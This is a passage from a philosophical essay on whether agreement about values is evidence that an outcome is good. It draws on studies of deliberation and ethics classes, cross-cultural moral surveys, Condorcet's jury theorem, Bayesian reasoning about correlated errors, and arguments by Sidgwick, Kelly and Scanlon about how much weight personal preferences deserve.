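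Two philosophers may therefore both flip the switch for incompatible reasons. One may think that saving more lives is always better, and the other that it is permissible to redirect a threat but not to create a new one. They will disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

The survey shows that years of reflection can leave a lot of disagreement, but not whether there was more or less of it at the start. Philosophers might have come to agree about the switch by studying ethics, or they might already have agreed when they were eighteen. People who find such questions silly, or can't stand to leave them open, probably choose another profession. Philosophers also read each other's books and attend each other's talks, so we can't treat the 1,785 answers as independent.

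### A class on eating meat

A teacher can avoid some of these problems by assigning students to different topics and comparing them afterwards. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a video about it, and spent 50 minutes discussing it in a group led by a teaching assistant.

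Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. Meat also fell from 52 to 45 percent of the first group's meal plan spending, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of data, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers tested 730 more students and again found that they bought less meat.

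The class moved students in one direction but increased their disagreement. If 29 percent of students think something is unethical, two students picked at random will disagree 41 percent of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71). At 43 percent, they will disagree 49 percent of the time. The increase could be a stage on the way to agreement, since any group that moves from one majority view to the opposite one has to pass through an even split. Reflection on this question could also leave people divided. Philosophers in the 2020 survey were also nearly evenly split, with 48 percent accepting that people may eat meat in ordinary circumstances and about 45 percent rejecting it.

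The effect of reflection is also hard to separate from the effect of the reading. In the later study, students read an article by James Rachels that argues for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. The footage may have corrected a failure to imagine what these farms are like, or it may have been chosen because it would upset people. If another group had read an equally good defence of eating meat, we could tell whether both groups moved towards the same view or each moved towards the view it had read about.

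### Discussion in groups

People may change their views more when they have to answer someone who disagrees. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied this with live crowds of 3,288 and 582 people in two countries. Participants privately rated how acceptable a controversial act was, from 0 to 10, in each of four scenarios, including one about ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks. They also rated their confidence. Groups of three then discussed each scenario for up to two minutes and wrote down a number all three could accept, or an X if they couldn't agree on one. Finally, everyone gave another private rating.

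Between 34 and 56 percent of people started at an extreme, choosing 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups agreed more often when their initial ratings were closer together, and when the person in the middle was confident and the people at the extremes were not. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays". The person in the middle had the most influence on the group's rating, which suggests that the groups were not simply averaging their views.

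The private ratings show whether people had changed their minds or only gone along with the others. When a group reached consensus, a member at one extreme tended to move towards the member at the other. For each extra point in one member's initial rating, the other's final rating was about 0.33 points higher. There was no such effect in groups that failed to agree. Navajas and colleagues also had 98 people rate the scenarios twice without talking to anyone, then put their answers into imaginary groups. The effect was absent there too, so it wasn't just the result of asking people twice. But people can still want to stick to a number they have just agreed to, even when they answer privately, and Navajas and colleagues did not ask them again months later.

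The average rating in a group became more extreme in 41.1 percent of debates, became less extreme in 42.5 percent, and stayed equally extreme in the rest. Moves towards the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for moves away from it. The net movement was just under 0.2 points per debate towards the middle.

A group can become more extreme as its members come to agree. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3. If they all settle on 9, their average becomes more extreme. Another group might start at 0, 1 and 10, with an average of 3.7, and settle on 1. The two groups now disagree with each other more than they did before, even though the members of each group agree.

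Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, describes the deliberative poll America in One Room, in which 523 Americans met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They read balanced briefing materials, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. They completed surveys before and after the event. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared the participants with a control group that answered the same questions, and found large reductions in polarisation.

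Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of these, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount. Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy* reports significant depolarisation on all 26. By either count, this is the best evidence in these studies that discussion can narrow disagreement in a large and varied group.

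How long the effect lasted is less clear. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the moderation as a short-run effect and asks readers why people went back to their old views. But Persuasion reports that participants voted in the 2020 presidential election largely in line with the policy preferences they had after the event. Both could be true, because a vote for president may depend on only a few of the 26 proposals.

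Most of the proposals were also means to other ends, so learning more facts could have brought people together without changing their values. Their values may have changed as well. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, thought they had developed empathy by learning how policies would affect other people in the room. That would be a case of vivid acquaintance. But everyone had the same briefing materials and attended the same event, where it may have felt awkward to be the one person who wouldn't compromise. We can't tell from the surveys how much each factor contributed.

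### Comparisons between countries

People in different countries have had less chance to influence each other. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people in 10 languages. Participants judged the switch and footbridge versions of the runaway trolley dilemma, and a third version in which the sidetrack loops back to the five people, so that diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a man on the loop.

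In all 42 countries, people accepted flipping the switch most often and pushing the man least often, with the loop in between. Three dilemmas can be ranked in six orders, so this many countries would almost never agree by chance. Awad and colleagues think the order comes from basic features of human thinking rather than cultural norms. But countries differed a lot in how many people accepted each sacrifice. People were less willing to accept the sacrifices in countries where it is hard to leave one's friends and find new ones, perhaps because seeming like someone who would sacrifice a friend is riskier there.

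So people in all 42 countries may rank the three acts the same way but disagree about whether to do any of them. Nobody asked them to reflect before they answered. Some philosophers who study these cases reject the common ranking and argue that pushing the man is no worse than flipping the switch.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' writings to compare a wider range of cultures. They started from a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour good, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave, and respecting other people's property. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* reports that they searched more than 600 sources on 60 societies. The sources showed how people judged one of these behaviours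 in 962 cases, and people considered it good in 961 of them. The exception was in the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

This is strong evidence that such rules are common, although anthropologists didn't record every rule in every society. But two villages that both admire bravery in their own fighters can still want opposite outcomes, like Hume's ambitious men. The rules also don't determine what to do when helping a relative means taking someone else's property, and societies may differ most over such conflicts. Curry told Quartz that everyone shares "a common moral code", but his evidence only shows that people approve of each rule taken separately. It describes the customs people live by, which may or may not survive reflection.

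### Separating conformity from independent agreement

None of these studies combines long reflection with good protection against conformity, but researchers could extend the method that Navajas and colleagues used. They could ask people to rate privately, from 0 to 10, how far a large charitable fund should favour future generations over people alive now. Each person would then join a random group of three, which would read the best arguments on both sides and discuss them over several weeks without communicating with other groups. Then everyone would give another private rating.

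Let the variance of the initial ratings be 9. If members of a group conform completely, they will all adopt their group's average. If the arguments are what moves people, everyone might instead move halfway towards the same answer, whichever group they are in. The variances would be:

| | Before | Conformity only | Arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All participants** | 9 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Averages of different groups** | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
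| **Members around their own group's average** | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |

Disagreement among all the participants would fall by about the same amount whether conformity or good arguments caused it, but a researcher could tell the two apart from the group averages. Conformity brings the members of each group closer to their own group's number and leaves the groups as far apart as before, whereas good arguments should bring the groups closer to each other. With 200 groups, chance would typically change the variance of the group averages by about 10 percent, so even a fall from 3 to 2 would be easy to detect.

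Real groups don't adopt their members' average view, because confident moderates have extra influence. That influence could bring the groups closer together even if the arguments had no effect. Another set of participants should therefore read the same material alone. If their ratings also converge, group pressure can't be the reason. A further set should give both ratings without reading or discussing anything, to show how much ratings change when people answer again.

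Half of the groups, and half of the people reading alone, should read the case for future generations first, and the rest should read the case for people alive now first. The groups that start with future generations might settle near 7 and the others near 3. If everyone read the arguments in the same order, the researchers would see close agreement without being able to tell that the order produced it.

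The material could also push everyone the same way. To check for this, teams with different views could each write a version, and the researchers would give each group one at random. Groups in different countries would help show whether agreement depends on a common culture. The researchers should end with cases that nobody has discussed, such as a fund that can help future people only by breaking a promise to someone alive now, because people who agree on the original question for different reasons will often disagree about these. A last private rating a year later would show how many people still held the view they had reached, after returning to friends and relatives who had not taken part.

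## Whether agreement is evidence that an outcome is good

Suppose researchers ran this experiment on the charitable fund, and a year later nearly everyone thought the fund should favour future generations, whichever case they had read first. The researchers could rule out group pressure and the order of the arguments as causes of the agreement. They still wouldn't know whether favouring future generations is better, because one bad argument might have persuaded everybody, or everybody might have started with the same bias.

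### Sidgwick's four conditions

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, gives agreement a necessary but limited role in moral knowledge. He lists four conditions that a principle must meet before anyone can be as certain of it as possible:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other principles that seem self-evident.
4. Nobody whose judgement is equally trustworthy denies it.

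His reason for the fourth condition is that truth is the same for all minds, so if one person affirms a principle and another denies it, at least one of them is mistaken. A person with no more reason to suspect the other mind than their own must then become neutral, at least temporarily. Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, explains that people's capacity for moral insight sometimes misleads them, so when two equally reliable people disagree, neither has a reason to assume that the other is the one who is mistaken.

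Sidgwick does not think agreement alone is enough to establish a moral principle. He observes that people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as what is right, although etiquette's only authority is custom. People may also agree on a principle only because it is vague. Nearly everyone thinks people should keep their promises, but they are less sure whether a promise still binds after the person who received it has died. Sidgwick thinks most common moral rules lose either clarity or general acceptance in this way.

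Hurka makes the same complaint about Sidgwick's own principle that people should aim at everyone's good. Most people accept it as one consideration among several, but Sidgwick needs it to override all the others, and many people reject that stronger version. Counting how many people agree about the future carries the same risk, since people who all want humanity to "flourish" may be picturing very different worlds.

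### Evidence of goodness, or goodness itself

A realist can claim that agreement indicates goodness, much as agreement among doctors indicates that a patient has measles. The doctors could all be wrong, because whether the patient has measles doesn't depend on their opinions. Some subjectivists claim instead that goodness consists in agreement under ideal conditions. On their view, ideal agreement is more like the votes in an election, which determine who wins. Present agreement is then like an opinion poll before the election, and it is good evidence only if people wouldn't change their minds much on reflection.

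If Street is right that reasons depend on each person's own values, other people's conclusions can help Ines predict what she would want after more thought, but only to the extent that those people resemble her.

Realists and subjectivists disagree about which causes make agreement less informative. Suppose that evolution gave nearly all humans a special concern for their own children, and that this concern would survive ideal reflection. A subjectivist who identifies goodness with ideal agreement has no further question to answer, but a realist still has to ask whether evolution led people to something true. Conformity can make agreement less informative on both views, since a preference that people hold only to fit in might not survive reflection.

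Observing agreement can't settle whether moral realism or antirealism is right. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an antirealist could both expect all humans to converge on the same ideals and still disagree about whether those ideals are really true.

### How likely people were to agree anyway

For a realist, the strength of the evidence depends on two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that reflective people would agree that one outcome is better than another if it really is better, and let *b* be the chance that they would agree if it isn't. For someone who starts at even odds, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

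P(better, given agreement) = a / (a + b)

If people fail to agree, the formula is the same with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *a* and *b*.

| Chance of agreement if the outcome is better (*a*) | Chance of agreement if it isn't (*b*) | Probability that it is better, after agreement | Probability that it is better, after no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
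| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 44% |

People are equally likely to agree on a truth in the first two rows, but their agreement is much weaker evidence in the second because something like a shared upbringing would probably have made them agree even if they were wrong. If Street's evolutionary argument is right, we should expect the third row, because natural selection would have given us the same values whether or not they were true. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* for values, because that would require a list of outcomes already known to be good. But we can look for explanations of the agreement that would work just as well if people were wrong.

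Philosophers have discussed this problem for centuries in connection with religion. Plato and Cicero both report the argument that God, or the gods, must exist because nearly everyone believes it. In 1998, Loren Meierding used Bayes' theorem to defend it as a valid inductive argument. In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) argues more cautiously that the popularity of a belief is evidence for it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why so many people hold it.

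Kelly illustrates this with ten people who do a hard sum. If they all get 138, someone who hasn't seen the sum can be fairly confident that the answer is 138, since ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if one of them worked it out and the rest copied, the ten answers are no better evidence than one. Agreement can also provide no evidence when everyone has reasoned well. Someone who has framed a butler for a crime knows that the public has excellent evidence against the butler, but also that their shared belief doesn't make his guilt any more likely.

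John Stuart Mill thought that other people's opinions were only second-hand evidence, and that a thinker should examine the reasons behind them instead. Kelly replies that even someone who has seen all the reasons may have weighed them badly. Learning that others weighed them the same way is a check against that mistake. So if Ines has heard every argument about the fund, it is still useful for her to learn what other careful people concluded.

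Kelly also explains why universal agreement seems so impressive. If everyone holds a belief, it can't be the result of one person's history, experiences or starting assumptions. This is a good reason to think a shared preference isn't idiosyncratic, but it doesn't rule out a cause that affects everyone. Kelly imagines a world where belief in God is hard-wired because it helped people's ancestors survive. He thinks people in that world would have weaker evidence than people who were born without the belief and all acquired it from experience.

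Critics of these arguments disagree about how much they have to show. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that agreement doesn't support realism if there is a possible explanation for it that doesn't involve moral facts. This standard is too easy for critics to meet, because a possible explanation raises *b* only in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and some explanations are far-fetched. Kelly thinks that a plausible rival explanation can weaken the evidence even before anyone has confirmed it, but that the evidence regains its strength if the rival explanation turns out to be false.

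### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet stated a theorem that seems to make a large majority very strong evidence. Pierre-Simon Laplace first proved it formally in 1812, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011) recount in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that every judge has the same chance of being right, which is more than half. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows and approaches 100 percent.

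| Number of judges | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 40% |
| **11** | 75% | 25% |
| **101** | 98% | 2% |

Among 11 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, we should expect between four and five errors. The majority is wrong if at least six judges err, which happens about a quarter of the time. Among 101 such judges, we should expect about 40 errors, and the majority is wrong only if at least 51 err, which is very unlikely. By the same arithmetic, if judges are usually wrong, a large majority of them is almost certain to be mistaken.

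The theorem therefore can't show whether people's judgements about value are trustworthy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give one reason to expect people to be right more often than wrong. Anyone who noticed that they were usually wrong could start believing the opposite of what they were inclined to believe. Weather forecasters could do this, since they find out the next day whether it rained. But a person who ranks a wild valley above a settled one never gets a result to compare with the ranking, so they could be wrong all their life without noticing.

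The theorem also doesn't help a subjectivist who thinks agreement makes things good. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that people's actual opinions don't determine which opinion is correct. Without that assumption, we couldn't say how often each judge is right before counting the judges.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Taking independence literally leads to absurd confidence in narrow majorities. Philosophers in the 2020 survey split about 48 to 45 percent in favour of eating meat in ordinary circumstances. If a thousand independent judges, each right 60 percent of the time, split like that, the majority would have 30 more members than the minority. Each extra member multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so starting from even odds, the odds that the majority is right would be about 190,000 to 1 (1.5³⁰).

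Opinions can be correlated even if people have never influenced each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who all feel more lenient when the sun is shining. If one of them wrongly acquits, the weather was probably good, so the others are more likely to make the same mistake.

We can estimate how much this shrinks a crowd. Suppose that *n* people each give a numerical rating, that each person's error has variance *v*, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The error in their average rating then has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For *m* independent people it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be equally informative:

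m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 101 people and a correlation of 0.2, *m* is 101/21, or about five. Adding more people hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here. The formula is only a rough guide for votes between two answers, but it suggests how much correlation weakens the evidence from a majority. If independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is correct 68 percent of the time with five judges and 98 percent with 101.

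The formula uses the correlation between people's errors, whereas the studies of faces and punishments measured the correlation between their ratings. Those ratings could correlate because people shared a bias, as the prejudiced judges did, or because they were responding to something real.

Three common causes probably make people's errors about value correlate, and they call for different remedies. Conformity is the easiest to deal with. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes an experiment in which Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. People reported very different movements at first, but their reports came closer together once they had to give them in a group. People may also value agreement for its own sake, as a football team needs everyone in the same colour but doesn't much care which. Asking people privately, before they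 have talked, removes much of this influence.

The influence of culture is harder to remove, because people bring it with them into the private interview. Suppose researchers question a hundred people in each of five countries. If everyone in a country makes the same errors, and different countries make independent ones, the five hundred answers provide only as much evidence as five independent answers. Adding a sixth country would help more than adding a thousand people in the first. Real countries have traded with, conquered and converted each other, so even forty countries may provide far less evidence than forty independent judges.

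Adding countries does not remove the influence of evolution, which has shaped people in all of them. A second theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann fits this case. They call a problem easy if the evidence and circumstances make each judge more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they make each judge more likely to be wrong. A problem is hard, for example, when a false negative on a pregnancy test misleads a whole team of doctors. Suppose that 70 percent of problems are easy, and that each judge is right 60 percent of the time on those and 40 percent of the time on the rest. Overall, one judge is then right 54 percent of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges about 60 percent, and a majority vote of 101 judges about 69 percent. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 70 percent, the share of easy problems.

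A crowd can be right less often than a single member. Suppose 60 percent of problems are easy, and each judge is right 95 percent of the time on those and 45 percent of the time on the hard ones. A single judge is then right 75 percent of the time. The majority of a huge crowd gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so it is right only 60 percent of the time. If natural selection has made some questions of value hard for humans, agreement on those questions makes the wrong answer look more secure.

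### Replies on behalf of agreement

A common cause doesn't always mislead. Jurors may all reach the same verdict because they have seen the same fingerprints, and that is a good reason to agree. Most people's belief that agony is bad also has a common cause, which is what agony is like. If a billion people believe this for that one reason, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than the judgement of one person who has been in agony, but that judgement could be very reliable. So correlation shows only that we can't count each person's belief as independent evidence. To discredit the belief itself, a critic needs a further argument that the cause misleads.

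Kelly makes two other replies for the defender of common consent. One is that relatively isolated peoples arrived at religious belief, so they can't all have copied it. The other is that even people who took a belief from their parents could have given it up after later experience or reflection, and most haven't. He admits that the strength of this second reply depends on how critically people hold the belief. A schoolboy who copies an answer at the start of an exam and hands it in at the end hasn't confirmed it. Similarly, a preference that people keep after moving abroad, changing their religion and raising children is better tested than one they keep because nobody around them has ever questioned it.

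Kelly still considers the lack of independence the best objection to the argument. He observes that nobody would think the case for Islam stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. The same goes for preferences about the world. If people who value wild places had larger families, more people would prefer wild valleys in a century, but that would give Ines no more reason to think that wild valleys are better.

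### Experts who share the same values

One way to avoid counting copied opinions is to rely on a few people who have thought hard, but Kelly warns against ignoring everyone else. If one person has watched ten draws from an urn of black and white marbles, and a second has watched six different draws, the first has better evidence but should still adjust their estimate towards the second's. After enough other people report their own draws, the first person's ten hardly matter. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, asking the studio audience worked much better than phoning a knowledgeable friend. But these examples depend on people having separate evidence, and moral philosophers mostly read the same books.

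Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, sets out three objections to the claim that convergence among expert reasoners under ideal conditions would prove moral realism. The experts might have reached different conclusions in a slightly different setting, just as one person might. They might happen to share subjective values. And what seems self-evident changes over time, so ideal reasoners born in the seventeenth century might have agreed on different views.

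The second objection is hard to answer by finding more experts, because the process that selects them may also select for certain values. People who enjoy abstract argument and will follow it to strange conclusions are more likely to become moral philosophers, and may also be more likely to favour simple, impartial principles. If so, philosophers would agree even if there were nothing to discover.

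Gloor doesn't think moral realism is true, but he says that convergence among experts would be relevant and surprising. To the first objection, he replies that the choice of setting wouldn't matter if the experts reached the same view alone and in company, with different books and advisers. To the second, he replies that people would still have learned something important to them, because reflection would lead everyone to the same view. This is a good reply for a subjectivist, but in making it Gloor concedes that convergence might not reveal anything independent of the experts' attitudes.

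Gloor's answer to the third objection is less convincing. He thinks morality involves taking an impartial standpoint, so past thinkers who didn't take one were answering a different question. Those who did take one showed surprising foresight. Jeremy Bentham, for example, opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. But if we leave out everyone who wasn't impartial, the rest are bound to agree about impartiality, just as Lewis's speaker can always find agreement by shrinking "we". Bentham also influenced later reformers, so some of our agreement with him may be copying. The agreement would be stronger evidence if reformers who had never come across his ideas had reached the same conclusions.

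### Agreement that counts for more

Agreement is stronger evidence that an outcome is good when people reach it independently. If a farmer, a nurse and a monk from countries with little contact all rank one future above another, they are less likely to have made the same mistake than three students of one teacher. Their agreement is also stronger evidence if they have different reasons, because a flaw in one person's argument then doesn't undermine the others. It is weaker evidence if all three arguments rest on the same intuition, or if each person already held the conclusion and looked for an argument to support it.

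Agreement between people who start with opposed interests can be even stronger evidence. A landlord and a tenant will tend to err in opposite directions about a fair rent. If their errors have a correlation of −0.5, the formula for effective crowd size gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the two are as informative as four independent people. But both must believe that the rent is fair. If they have only settled on a figure both can accept, their agreement mostly reflects their bargaining power.

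Agreement is also valuable evidence when it goes against people's inclinations. Sidgwick warns that people tend to call whatever they desire desirable, so when people praise an outcome they would enjoy, we can explain their praise without supposing that the outcome is good. Desire less easily explains why students who like meat come to think it wrong to eat meat from factory farms, or why rich people support a tax on themselves. In terms of Bayes' theorem, their inclinations make *b* smaller. But we still have to rule out other explanations, such as that some cultures admire self-denial and their members may be biased towards whatever requires sacrifice from them.

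Agreement is also stronger evidence when it is more detailed. Two people who rank two outcomes at random will agree half the time, but if they rank five, they will agree only once in 120 times on average, because there are 120 possible rankings. Detailed agreement also meets Sidgwick's demand for precision, since people can't easily hide a disagreement behind a vague word.

Nearly everyone would probably share Ines's preference for ending a painful disease over putting up a monument, but much of that agreement would be easy to explain, because people don't want to catch the disease. Agreement would be stronger evidence that ending the disease is good if people still chose it when the disease affected only strangers on another continent and they had to pay for it themselves. It is less obvious how natural selection would explain that choice, although a shared religious or moral education still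 might.

### What persistent disagreement shows

Disagreement is evidence against an outcome being better only to the extent that we would expect people to agree if it were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports Derek Parfit's argument that it was too early to expect much agreement, because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time and religion had held it back before then. If he is right, our situation may be the one in the last row of the table of probabilities, where *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1. A failure to agree then lowers the probability that the outcome is better only from 50 to 44 percent, while agreement would raise it to 75 percent. But this argument will get weaker if philosophers still disagree after another thousand years.

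Realists can attribute some moral disagreement to self-interest as well as to disputes about facts. Self-interest makes people resist moral views that condemn what they do, which may be why they disagree more about ethics than about chemistry. The disagreements that trouble realists most are those that would persist even if nobody were misinformed or biased.

It is hard to find a clear example of a moral disagreement that would survive ideal reflection. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white people in the American South were more accepting of violent responses to insults than those in the North. They traced this to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for retaliating helped protect a family's cattle. John Doris and other philosophers think this disagreement might survive ideal reflection, since neither side seems to be missing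 a fact. But the Southerners and Northerners hadn't spent years trying to make their moral views systematic. Philosophers have done that, but they disagree about the right method of reflection, so they can't easily tell whether the other side has used it properly.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that antirealists can't treat disagreement as evidence against realism without also treating agreement as evidence for it. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* rejects this symmetry because agreement can have many other causes. Each is partly right. By Bayes' theorem, if a lack of agreement lowers the probability of realism, agreement must raise it. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose the probability that people would eventually agree is 0.95 if realism is true and 0.8 if it isn't. If the probability of realism starts at 50 percent, agreement would raise it only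 to 54 percent, while lasting disagreement would lower it to 20 percent.

Lasting disagreement about some values wouldn't refute realism about others. Enoch points out in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realists need only claim that some moral truths are objective. People might disagree forever about whether a valley should stay wild, because neither outcome is better, and still be right that torture is bad.

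Disagreement can also lower Ines's confidence in a belief without giving her a reason to change what she wants. Suppose she believes that a wild valley is objectively better, and her neighbour, whom she considers equally careful and reliable, believes that a settled one is. If each of them is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the wild valley is better goes back to 50 percent, which is the neutrality Sidgwick described. If she only prefers the wild valley, and doesn't claim that everyone should, she and her neighbour want different things and neither has to be mistaken.

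## How much weight to give preferences that others do not share

Even if neither Ines nor her neighbour has made a mistake, Ines has to decide how much her wish for a wild valley should count, which depends on how she uses it. If she moves into a cottage beside a wild valley, the preference guides her own life. If she asks her neighbour to help pay for a fence around the valley, it becomes a claim on someone else's help. If she leaves her fortune to whichever plan for the region would lead to the best future, it affects her judgement about a world that everyone shares.

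If a woman has a preference that others do not share, hardly anyone would tell her to ignore it when she chooses a cottage, since she is the one who will live there. The case for discounting it gets stronger when other people have to pay for what she wants or live with the result.

### A weight for personal preferences

To compare futures, Ines could give each one a score of

S + wI

where S is how good the future is by the values she shares with other people, I is how well it satisfies preferences that are peculiar to her, and w is the weight she gives those preferences. Suppose future A has an S of 10 and an I of 0. Future B, in which the valley stays wild, has an S of 7 and an I of 5.

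| Weight (*w*) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 7 |
| **0.3** | 10 | 8.5 |
| **0.6** | 10 | 10 |
| **1** | 10 | 12 |

B wins only if w exceeds 0.6, because it is 3 points worse than A on shared values and 5 points better on hers. If B's S were 9, it would win as soon as w exceeded 0.2. So even someone who gives personal preferences little weight may follow them when the options are nearly tied on shared values.

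A realist could treat w as the probability that Ines has noticed something that really is good about wild valleys, which would make S + wI an expected value. For a subjectivist, w is how much Ines wants her own peculiarities to shape a world she shares with others.

On either view, she needs a reason to count her own personal preferences and leave out her neighbour's. Suppose his preferences favour A by 4 points on the same scale, and she gives them the same weight, w, as hers. A then scores 10 + 4w and B scores 7 + 5w, so B wins only if w is more than 3 and loses at any weight between 0 and 1.

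### Claims on other people's help

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that caring more about the monument gives the man as strong a claim to strangers' help with it as he would have to their help getting enough to eat. How much they owe him depends on what he needs the help for, and may not match how much he cares about it.

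Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He thinks subjective standards conflict badly with our intuitions about which claims are urgent. But he admits that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and may be circular. The circularity might arise when we tell a man who wants a monument more than food that food is more urgent. If our reason is that most people want food more, we are still relying on preferences, just not his. If our reason is that hunger is worse than having no monument, we are assuming what he denies.

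Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, rejects Scanlon's argument about whether to give poor people cash or goods such as food. How much help someone is owed is indeed a separate question from what form it should take. A man's hunger may entitle him to fifty dollars a week, but it doesn't follow that strangers should give it to him as groceries. If they give him cash and he buys stone for a monument, they pay no more than they would for another man who buys bread.

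Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that if someone has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he may have an even stronger reason to climb than to get rid of a headache, but other people have little reason to care whether he reaches the top. Nagel calls reasons like this "reasons of autonomy" because they come from a person's own desires, projects and commitments.

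The climber's feelings should be considered separately, since a crushing disappointment is bad in much the way a headache is. In 2012, the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguished feelings from the satisfaction of preferences, using the example of Boston baseball fans who desperately wanted the Red Sox to win the 2004 World Series. He thinks their happiness at the win mattered morally to other people, but the mere satisfaction of their preference did not.

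One reader with more sympathy for preferences found these examples paternalistic. A stranger who touches an unconscious patient without her consent wrongs her, even if she feels nothing and never finds out. The reader argued that the best explanation is that she didn't want it to happen. This is a good reply to Hausman because it shows that some preferences matter apart from anyone's feelings. It gives less support to the man with the monument, because nearly everyone shares the patient's desire to control who touches their body, and respecting her preference only requires people to leave her alone.

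### Changing other people's minds

If Ines can't demand help, she could try to persuade people to want what she wants. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considers attempts to change society's values over the long term, for example by making people care more about animals, God or their ancestors. He thinks such a change would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

One of Christiano's objections is that advocates compete with people who have other values when they could cooperate. If Ines spends $10,000 on posters for wild valleys and her neighbour spends $10,000 on posters for new houses, public opinion may end up where it started. They could have given the $20,000 to research on a disease both want to end. He also expects most of the advocates' influence to fade. He estimated that persuading another 10 percent of the world to share his values would make the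 future less than 1 percent better through its effect on values in the far future.

Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, is more hopeful that advocacy can have a lasting influence on society or whatever succeeds it. Whether advocacy is also a contest depends on how people do it. One early supporter of spreading values came to accept much of Christiano's case for compromise, but still thinks everyone should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they care about. Ines could take her neighbour for a walk in the valley at dawn, and he could introduce her to a family with nowhere to live. Either might learn something that way, but they are unlikely to learn anything from the posters.

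Another reply to Christiano is that some of those affected can't take part in the contest. A hen can't bargain or put up posters, so nobody will oppose the people who profit from ignoring her unless someone does it on her behalf. Her advocate is adding an interest that the others left out, rather than asking for more weight for the advocate's own tastes. But someone who campaigns on behalf of their ancestors may describe the campaign the same way. To tell the cases apart, we need a view about who has interests, and people disagree about that too.

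### Planning for a world without agreement

Ines may also wonder how much to care about the distant future if people will never agree on what would make it good. The proponent of the convergent morality thesis argues that our plans should heavily discount worlds in which each person ends up with different values. In such a world, most people will eventually want something far from what you would want, so saving it does less good by your standards. If your own later values are just as hard to predict, you have little reason to prefer a flawed world based on them to one based on a reasonable stranger's values.

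We might plan for convergence because our efforts would achieve more if people converged, without assuming that they probably will. In the same way, a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has will treat the only treatable one, even if the other is equally likely.

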